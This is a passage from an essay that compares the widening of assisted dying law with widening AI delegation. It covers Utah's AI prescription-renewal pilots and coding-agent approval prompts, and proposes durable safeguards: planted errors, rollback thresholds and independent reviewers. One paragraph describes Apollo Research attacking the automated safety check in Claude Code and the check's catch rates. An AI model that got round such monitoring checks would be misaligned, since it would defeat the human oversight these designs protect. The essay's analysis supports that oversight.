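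But Deliens goes too far in treating such findings as evidence that there is no slope. Like Chambers, Deliens defines the slope too strictly, as an "inevitable" expansion. We also cannot tell from a count of diagnoses whether a relative pressed a patient or a doctor overlooked a treatment. Wels and Hamarat conclude that Belgium's safeguards appear effective, but they analysed only cases that doctors reported, on forms that the doctors filled in themselves. Their results are good evidence against a surge among psychiatric patients, but weak evidence about mistakes in individual cases.

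In Belgium, the share of assisted dying cases involving patients whom doctors did not expect to die soon rose from 7% in 2003 to 21% in 2023, according to the Nuffield Trust. A critic could reasonably worry about this increase. But the law allowed such cases from the start, so calling the increase harmful requires an argument that these patients should not have qualified.

The evidence on automation is just as uneven. The best-supported changes are two-pilot jets and Waymo's driverless cars, and the automated check on coding agents probably made most users safer. The Cruise accident and the misuse of the FAA's single-pilot exemption count against relaxing limits. Utah's pilot programs are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Outsiders don't have the figures they would need to judge British automated decisions or American targeting.

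The third claim is therefore unproven in most of the cases, though it may still be true. The evidence for or against it is strongest where someone measured the outcome before and after a limit was widened, but few of the people who widened these limits arranged for that.

### Is refusing the first step right?

Even if the first three claims were true, they would not by themselves justify refusing the first step. Volokh says the decision depends on how much one likes the first step, how much one dislikes the later one, and how likely the first is to lead to the second. Suppose the first step does 2 units of good and the later one would do 10 units of harm. In the invented example above, with a baseline of 20% at each review, taking the first step adds 16 percentage points of risk, or 1.6 units of expected harm, so it is worth taking. With a baseline of 10%, it adds 42 points, or 4.2 units,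 so refusing is better.

Volokh accepts that someone who thinks the later step would be terrible may start with a presumption against even small changes, though strong evidence can overturn it. But Volokh also warns that a measure most people consider beneficial may fail because a few swing voters fear what comes next, and everyone then loses the benefit.

Refusing a limited change can also bring about the outcome that people hoped to avoid. Volokh gives the example of voters who become so angry at the lack of any gun control that they demand a total ban. Something similar may have happened in Canada, where Parliament kept a complete ban on assisted dying until the Supreme Court struck it down and described a right broader than the law Parliament then passed. We can't know whether an earlier, narrow law would have satisfied the court.

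Coding agents are a more everyday example. Asking users to approve every action was the cautious option, but it led many of them to turn the prompts off or allow almost everything. Refusal can also fail, as when Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

Refusing a first step makes most sense when the later step would be very harmful and hard to undo, when the first step brings little benefit, and when whoever refuses can prevent the later one. Automating a nuclear launch meets the first two conditions and, for the government that controls the weapons, much of the third. Letting software renew a common blood pressure prescription does not clearly meet any of them. Most of the cases fall in between, and for those the choice of safeguards matters more than whether to allow the first step.

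### How far the comparison with assisted dying holds

Several patterns appear in both assisted dying and AI delegation. Officials stretch vague terms to cover more cases. Reviewers face a growing number of cases and spend less time on each. The doctor or company under review often supplies the main record of what happened. People also point to similar cases that the rules treat more generously.

Rights, however, work differently in the two fields. In Canada, patients widened the law by claiming a constitutional right to an assisted death. No AI system in these cases claimed a right to prescribe drugs or fly a plane. Companies can ask for equal treatment, and Utah's officials accepted a version of that argument when they compared an AI system with telehealth services. But the people whom a machine judges also have rights, and these tend to support tighter limits. The woman who was refused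 a loan by a German bank used her rights to extend the EU's ban to credit scores.

Another difference is that an AI system can improve after its limit is set. Doctors are probably not much better at predicting whether a patient will die within six months than they were when Oregon chose that limit, but an AI company may replace its model several times during a one-year pilot. A limit that suited the first version could be needlessly strict for the fourth. Widening the limit may then be the correct response to new evidence, and keeping the old one may do harm.

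Many engineers expect human control over AI to loosen as confidence in it grows. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from banking and defence to cars and telecoms. Nearly all treated a human in the loop, a person who controls or approves what the AI does, as the normal arrangement for now. An engineering consultant who works on underwater robots for energy companies wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Interviewees from educational technology, software modernisation and the car industry expected much the same.

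These engineers are describing a planned widening, which is only as sound as the evidence for their confidence. It becomes erosion when a team skips the tests that would supply that evidence, as in a case the same consultant recalled. The team gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests, and the $5 million vehicle went off course during a trial and set off its emergency shutdown. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not autonomy itself.

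A software architect who works on driver assistance told Bosch and colleagues that methods for proving such systems safe lag two, three or four steps behind their use. If so, engineers may stop requiring a human to supervise a system because it has seemed to work, before anyone can show that it is safe enough. Several interviewees added that AI produces work faster than people can check it, which gives companies another reason to stop checking, whether or not the system is reliable enough.

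The interviews are limited evidence. The researchers found participants largely through their own professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample, and engineers' expectations are not a record of what their companies did. Bosch and colleagues had once described AI adoption as a ladder of five levels, but they dropped that picture because organisations did not climb in a single direction. One company might give AI wide authority over writing code and almost none over system design, so the image of a slope on which everything slides together also needs correcting.

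The sources of pressure differ as well. On assisted dying, most of the pressure came from patients and campaigners, who usually described people suffering under the existing rule. AI delegation also has sympathetic cases, such as patients with no family doctor, but it saves money and time for whoever delegates. A company that keeps a careful human check may lose customers to one that drops it, a competitive pressure that compassion for a patient near death does not create.

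In defence, competition alone may remove a limit. An architect of military surveillance systems told Bosch and colleagues that national law, not the technology, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions in the architect's field, and that the law would change quickly in an active conflict. Such a limit could look secure for years and then disappear within weeks, without a series of small steps.

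AI delegation also changes much faster than assisted dying law. Victoria took eight years to amend its law, while Anthropic made automated approval the default about five months after first offering it. A legislature that reviews a law every five years would take 25 years to complete the five reviews in the calculation. A software company could complete five in one year, before researchers had finished studying the effects of the first change. Sometimes people adopt AI before there are any rules for it. At one national government's digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day while managers were still writing the policy.

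Finally, nearly every assisted dying law starts with a request from the patient. People affected by an AI decision often haven't requested anything. Job applicants don't choose the software that rejects them, and pedestrians don't choose the software that drives a car. Legislators can't rely on the affected person's consent to justify these decisions, so the other safeguards have to provide more protection. This difference is smaller for coding agents, whose users choose them, and for Utah's patients, who can ask for a physician instead.

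*The social consequences of AI delegation* raises a related concern, that there may be no one to hold responsible when people hand a judgement to a general AI system. When they hand it to a doctor or lawyer, they can question the advice, and professional rules apply if it goes badly. The concern applies less to the cases here, because Utah's patients can sue and California can suspend a permit, but those remedies exist only because a legislature or agency provided them.

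### Eight cases chosen because they are known

Eight cases are too few to yield a rate, and they are not a random sample, since each is here because people argued about it and left records. A limit that nobody challenges produces no court rulings or newspaper stories, so the collection probably overstates how often limits move. But erosion that goes unnoticed also leaves few records, which biases the collection the other way. For example, we know how little attention users pay to a coding agent's prompts only because Anthropic ran an experiment.

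The cases also influenced one another. Australian states copied Victoria, Britain inherited its rule from the EU, and American campaigners coordinated across states. The eight rows therefore provide less evidence than eight independent cases would.

Larger comparisons have the same problem. *Assisted dying in practice* (Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on Nuffield Trust's 15 jurisdictions, included only rich places with more than three million people that had legalised assisted dying by 2023. Those criteria were sensible for a study of how such laws work, but they exclude the Australian Capital Territory, which has no time limit, and every place that refused to legalise, which could serve as the baseline. Scobie and colleagues caution that differences in law, culture and health care make their findings hard to apply elsewhere, even to Britain, and applying them to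 software is much harder to justify.

Short records are another weakness, especially for AI. If a limit has a 30% chance of widening each year, it has a 70% chance of surviving its first year but only a 3% chance of surviving ten, so a year without change in Utah would tell us very little. *Wrong Side of the World*, a paper critical of Britain's use of Australian evidence, recounts that Australian witnesses assured British legislators that Victoria had not changed its Act. They were right at the time, but Victoria's health minister later announced plans to rewrite the law.

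A single lasting limit, such as Oregon's six-month rule, does not prove that limits are generally safe either. If each review had a 30% chance of loosening a limit, about one limit in six would survive five reviews by luck alone. To learn more, researchers would need to list a large group of limits on the day they took effect, including dull ones, and follow all of them for years. This work has barely begun for AI delegation, because most studies so far ask people whether they use or would use AI advice, and few observe what people let AI decide.

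## How to design safeguards that last

A limit on an AI system can expire because nobody votes to renew it, be interpreted too broadly because its wording is vague, or remain officially in force after reviewers have stopped reading what they are supposed to check. Each of these failures calls for a different design, and every design has a drawback, usually that it takes more time. Utah's prescribing pilots are a good place to try out these designs because the state has published the pilots' terms.

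### Choosing what expires

Suppose 45 members of a 100-seat legislature want an AI system to go on renewing prescriptions, 45 want to stop it, and ten are undecided. Neither side can pass a bill, so the outcome depends on what the original drafters set to expire. The system stops if its permission expires, but it gains new powers if a limit on it expires instead.

A permission that expires is less likely to continue through inertia, because its supporters have to make their case again. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ran for 12 months, and the company had to request any extension at least 30 days before the end. When a limit has an expiry date, as with Canada's exclusion of mental illness from assisted dying, the people who want to keep the limit have to make the case for it.

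An expiring permission creates uncertainty, so a company may not invest in a service that could end within a year. Patients who rely on the service also give the regulator a reason to renew the permission whatever the evidence shows. A plan for moving patients back to physicians reduces the pressure to renew. The regulator should also have to publish the evidence behind each renewal, or renewals will become routine.

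An expiry date makes sense for a stopgap limit, such as a ban on a new software version while testers look for a particular fault. Most other limits are safer with a review date than with an expiry date.

### Fixed lines for permission, open standards for refusal

Permissions written in vague terms tend to widen. If Utah had let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for "low-risk drugs", the company could have argued for adding one drug after another. The agreement instead attaches a list of drugs and forbids the system to renew any others, so a pharmacist can check a drug against the list in seconds.

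A fixed list will include some drugs it shouldn't and leave out others that would be safe. Utah's first list included flecainide, which the state later removed. An open standard can correct for such mistakes if it can only make the limits stricter. In Utah, a pharmacist with any clinical concern can send a renewal to a physician, even if the drug is on the list. A vague power to refuse can still harm patients by delaying their medicine, but it cannot expand what the AI is allowed to decide.

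A clear limit may also be easy to change. The agreement lets the Office's director amend the company's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. This makes the protocol easy to tighten but equally easy to loosen. A better rule would let the director tighten the protocol immediately but require public notice before loosening it.

### A separate approval for each category

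Permission for one task can be used to argue for permitting the next. Requiring separate approval for each new category, based on its own evidence, guards against this. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described every agreement as a controlled test of "one particular mode of delivery".

The definition of "category" should cover more than the company's name. A new class of drugs, a new group of patients and a move from renewals to first prescriptions should each count as a new category. So should a major change to the AI model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

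Approving each permission separately is slow, and some of the repetition is wasteful. A system that identifies patients correctly when renewing asthma drugs will probably do so for blood pressure drugs, so the regulator could accept the old evidence on identification and ask for new evidence on clinical judgement. Separate approvals also make it easy to overlook their combined effect. Ten modest permissions may together leave a clinic with no physician who regularly renews prescriptions, so someone should review the whole programme once a year.

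### Who has to prove what

Victoria loosened its assisted dying law partly to match its neighbours, and Utah's officials resisted a stricter rule on medical records partly because telehealth companies don't face one. Such comparisons would not be sufficient if anyone who wanted to widen a permission had to show that the wider version was safe enough. European regulators required this of aircraft manufacturers who wanted only one pilot at the controls during cruise.

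Many patients in Utah have no regular doctor, and some of them will run out of medicine if the system can't renew their prescriptions. A fair test compares the system with what happens to those patients now, including the missed doses, and not with an attentive physician they don't have. The regulator also has to say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise the company can never meet the burden of proof, and the rule amounts to a ban.

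Competition is another reason to set fixed minimum safeguards. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that AI agents competing on speed and price will have an incentive to skip expensive checks. It proposes "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as handling health data. These floors protect careful companies from losing customers to careless ones, but they also raise prices. The paper warns that safety could become a luxury and recommends a basic level of reliability for every user.

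### Reviewers who do not work for the operator

A reviewer with a stake in the result may let errors through. In Belgium, a euthanasia doctor co-chaired the commission that approved a case he had handled himself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output be responsible for approving it. They also recommend removing productivity targets that punish careful reviewers. For example, a physician whom Doctronic pays for each prescription renewal reviewed loses money by spending ten minutes on a difficult one.

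Independent review also matters before launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked that people with medical backgrounds review every proposal before it takes effect. The state had consulted some people with such backgrounds about Doctronic, but not the Board.

Independent testers can also keep their test material secret. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the automated check in Claude Code. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the check, then retested the check on a second set that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Reusing the first set would not have shown whether the check had improved in general or only on those examples.

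Outside reviewers cost money, need access to private data and may lack the operator's detailed knowledge. They may also be lenient with a company that can replace them. The regulator can reduce this leniency by choosing the reviewers and making the company pay for them.

### Publishing refusals and breaches

A low count of breaches can mean careful operators or weak enforcement, so outsiders need more detailed figures. Utah's agreement requires monthly reports on how many renewals the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed.

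Reviewers should examine refusals as closely as approvals. Doctronic's system referred 28% of early requests to a physician. If that fell to 10%, the company might have removed needless referrals or the system might have become careless. Reviewers couldn't tell which from the figure alone, but they would know where to look. Regulators should also publish complaints, breaches and what they did about each breach.

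Reporting duties can erode too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adjusted the scope of the data Doctronic reports "by mutual agreement", starting with safety measures and leaving economic and health outcomes until later. That order is sensible, and the Office disclosed the change. But if a regulator and a company can agree to collect less data, they should tell the public beforehand and explain why.

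Publication can also cause problems. In a small category, a few details may identify a patient. A company that knows the public will judge it by its refusal rate may adjust the system to produce a reassuring number.

### How little a clean record proves

Doctronic's first stage originally covered 250 patients, and Nolla's covers 100. Suppose physicians review 250 decisions and find none that would have caused harm. If the true share of harmful decisions is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 1,200 harmful decisions annually.

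If no failures appear in a set of cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of cases. After 100 cases without a failure, the rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful decision. To illustrate how much this assumption matters, we can use the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of people approving coding commands. That setting is very different, and physicians checking prescriptions may do far better.

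| Cases reviewed, no harm found | Highest true rate still possible, perfect reviewers | Highest true rate still possible, reviewers who catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

If 2% of the system's decisions were wrong, 250 cases would include about five errors. Perfect reviewers would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors would have about a 51% chance (0.99728²⁵⁰), so a regulator would learn almost nothing about the system from their clean record.

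Human review is even weaker in later stages. Public Citizen objects that in staged pilots it becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians review a random 5%. The sample will contain one wrong renewal every two months on average. At the 13.6% catch rate, reviewers would notice one about every 15 months, which is longer than the pilot's first term.

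All of this assumes that future cases resemble the ones under review. If the company changes the model or the patients become sicker, the count should start again.

Gathering enough evidence may be practical for commonly renewed drugs. At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take physicians about 250 hours, and at 100 renewals a week, the stage would last 30 weeks. But a drug with 20 renewals a week would need almost three years, so for rarer drugs the regulator has to accept weaker evidence, keep a physician involved or rely on other kinds of test.

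### Planting known errors

A regulator can measure the catch rate by planting errors among real cases. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and Anthropic's test of coding commands worked similarly.

For prescriptions, independent physicians and pharmacists could write fictional renewal requests, each with a mistake that a careful reviewer should find in the file. In one, the patient takes another drug that interacts dangerously with the one being renewed. In another, the dose on the bottle differs from the dose in the pharmacy record. In both, the AI system's recommendation is to renew. Software would mix these requests with real ones at random times, including the end of long shifts, and a technical block would keep them from reaching a pharmacy. Afterwards, the reviewer would learn which cases were planted.

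The test also has to count how many good renewals reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but help no patients.

A few planted errors aren't enough to measure precisely how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%.

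The catch rate then helps to estimate how many real errors physicians miss. If physicians find six serious errors in 1,000 genuine renewals and catch 60% of planted errors of the same kind, the system probably made about ten serious errors, and the physicians missed about four of them.

Planting errors tests only whether reviewers catch mistakes that are visible in the file, and invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers should know that the regulator tests them. They will probably then read more carefully, which is good for patients, but the measured rate will apply only as long as the testing continues.

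Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees. People who fear for their jobs will look for signs that a case is fake. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Publishing results for the whole team, without names, would reduce the fear further.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is no substitute for testing them with planted errors. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded 23 instances in which people overseeing a coding agent made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example. These checks would not necessarily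 have exposed the defect. Oversight improved in a second round, so practice may help.

### When corrections hide a failing system

Good reviewers can make an AI system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and physicians catch 80% of its errors. Patients then receive the right decision 98% of the time. A regulator who looks only at the decisions that reach patients might conclude that the system is 98% accurate and remove the physicians. The share of wrong decisions would then rise from 2% to 10%.

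Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. The paper separates the system's raw success rate from the success rate after correction:

corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × catch rate

In Azevedo's example, the system gets 66.7% of cases right on its own, and 70% of its errors are caught and corrected. The corrected results are therefore right 90% of the time, which makes the system look 35% more competent than it is. In simulations, a rule that granted authority based on corrected results granted 36% too much. Masking can also hide a decline. In the prescribing example, if the system's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the accuracy patients see would fall only from 99% to 98%.

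The remedy is to record each decision before and after correction, and to use only the uncorrected decisions when deciding whether to reduce review. Utah partly does this by collecting agreement rates. But when Utah said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, a practitioner was still authorising every request, so the absence of reports reflects the system and the practitioner together and is weak evidence of how the system would do alone.

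The formula can also show that a plan will not work. If the raw success rate is 55%, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, they have to review at least 85% of cases. If they catch only 13.6%, even reviewing every case would raise the success rate only to about 61%. Azevedo concludes that in such a case the operator should not delegate the task under that design. The operator needs a better system, better reviewers or a narrower task.

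The formula is simple arithmetic, but the wider theory has had little testing. Azevedo tested it on one reconstructed software workflow and in simulations built on the theory's assumptions. The model also assumes that reviewers catch errors at a fixed rate, although real reviewers catch fewer as they tire.

### Fewer requests that deserve an answer

If regulators require human approval for every step, reviewers might stop reading the requests, as many users of coding agents did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends letting low-risk, predictable steps run without interruption and making approval more demanding in uncertain or unusual cases. In those cases, the reviewer might have to write a reason before approving. The paper also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before any action that people cannot undo.

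Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI system's recommendation. This takes longer, but makes it much harder for reviewers to agree with the system out of habit.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A likely reason is that the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. A regulator can test for this ability by checking whether most of a system's errors are in the cases it refers to a person.

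The risk of this approach is that nobody checks the system's confident mistakes, because the system decides which cases people see. People still have to review a random sample of its confident decisions, with planted errors mixed in.

### Deciding in advance when to pull back

A rollback threshold sets in advance what result will restore the stricter rule, so officials can't keep finding reasons to delay once a service is popular. In Claude Code, for example, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval if an automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

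*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a similar "circuit breaker" for permissions in general, which would immediately cancel an agent's access if its record suddenly worsened or it behaved suspiciously. Utah's version leaves more to officials' judgment. According to News From The States, the Office may modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, but the signed agreement doesn't give numbers for those benchmarks.

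Any numerical threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. Legion Health has to reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 96.4% would pass about 5% of the time. Larger samples reduce both kinds of error but take longer to collect. A minimum wait before the company can try again also helps, because it stops the system from switching back and forth every few weeks.

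A rollback works only if people are able to take over the decisions. Claude Code returns control to users who, according to Anthropic's own evidence, miss most of the dangerous commands. A clinic that has let its system renew prescriptions for two years may not have enough physicians to take over at short notice, and those it has may be out of practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests giving people some tasks that the AI system could do, to maintain their skills. If physicians handled a random 5% of renewals without seeing the system's recommendation, they would stay in practice and the regulator would get a comparison group.

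### The case against limits that are hard to change

These safeguards all make it harder to widen a permission, even when widening it is right. A law requiring three pilots forever would have added cost without making anyone safer. If Waymo's cars have 85% fewer serious crashes, people in a city suffer avoidable injuries each year the cars are delayed. A strict limit may also outlast the version of the AI system it was written for.

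The usual reply is to schedule a review in the rule itself, naming the date, who will carry it out and what evidence they will consider. Supporters of change then know when their case will be heard. This works better than requiring a two-thirds vote for any change, which would make bad limits as hard to remove as good ones.

But scheduled review doesn't fully answer the objection. People may suffer harm before the review date, so the regulator should be able to hold an early review when strong new evidence appears. Reviews also create regular opportunities for lobbying, and a limit that is voted on every year has more chances to be removed. The review should therefore consider tightening the rule as seriously as loosening it. A schedule also can't ensure that anyone follows the review, since both Canada and Victoria loosened their assisted dying laws without a scheduled review recommending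 it. A duty to publish a reply to the review would at least make it harder to loosen a rule quietly.

### A specimen rule for renewing prescriptions

The following rule would let an AI system renew prescriptions for common blood pressure drugs. The numbers are illustrative, and a riskier task would need stricter ones.

1. The system may renew an adult's existing prescription for any of the ten drugs in the annex, at the same dose, for up to 90 days. It may not do anything else. A patient, pharmacist or physician may send any request to a physician for any reason.

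2. The permission ends after 12 months. The regulator may renew it only in a published decision that sets out the evidence. If the permission ends, the company must pay for physicians to handle its patients' renewals for 90 days.

3. In stage one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The regulator chooses the physicians, the company pays for them through the regulator, and their pay does not depend on how many renewals they approve. They record their own decision before they see the system's.

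4. The regulator plants at least 100 known errors among the stage one cases. It publishes the team's catch rate and the share of good renewals that the team refused, without naming anyone.

5. The company may apply for stage two after physicians have reviewed 3,000 real decisions by the same version of the system. They must have caught at least 90% of the planted errors and found no real decision by the system that could have caused serious harm. With a 90% catch rate, this leaves a true rate of up to about 0.11% possible. If the catch rate is lower, the regulator must improve the review and start the count again.

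6. In stage two, the system may send renewals straight to the pharmacy. Within two working days, physicians review a random 10% of them, with planted errors still in the mix. Physicians also decide another random 5% of requests themselves, without seeing the system's recommendation.

7. If a renewal contributes to serious harm, the system stops issuing renewals that day until independent investigators report. If physicians would have refused more than 15 of the last 500 renewals they reviewed, the system returns to stage one for at least 90 days. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would almost never cross that line, while one that is wrong 5% of the time would cross it about 98% of the time if the physicians caught every error. If physicians catch fewer than 80% of the last 100 planted errors, the system stops until the regulator has fixed the review, because returning to stage one would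 only send more cases to people who are missing errors.

8. Each new drug class, patient group or type of decision needs its own application and starts in stage one. Before a new version of the system goes live, it must pass a test on cases that the company has never seen. A major change to the model returns the system to stage one.

9. Whoever wants to widen the permission must show that patients would be at least as safe as they are under the present arrangements, including patients who now go without medicine. The fact that another state or company allows something is not enough. The regulator may tighten the rule immediately, but must give 60 days' public notice before loosening it.

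10. Every month, the regulator publishes the number of requests, renewals, refusals and referrals, the physicians' disagreements with the system before any correction, and all complaints and breaches, with the action it took on each. It combines small categories where the details could identify a patient.

11. Nine months after the start, and every two years after that if the permission continues, a panel that includes physicians, pharmacists and patients recommends whether to widen, keep, narrow or end the permission. Anyone may ask for an earlier review by submitting new evidence. The regulator must publish a reply within 60 days, and if it rejects the panel's advice, it must explain why.
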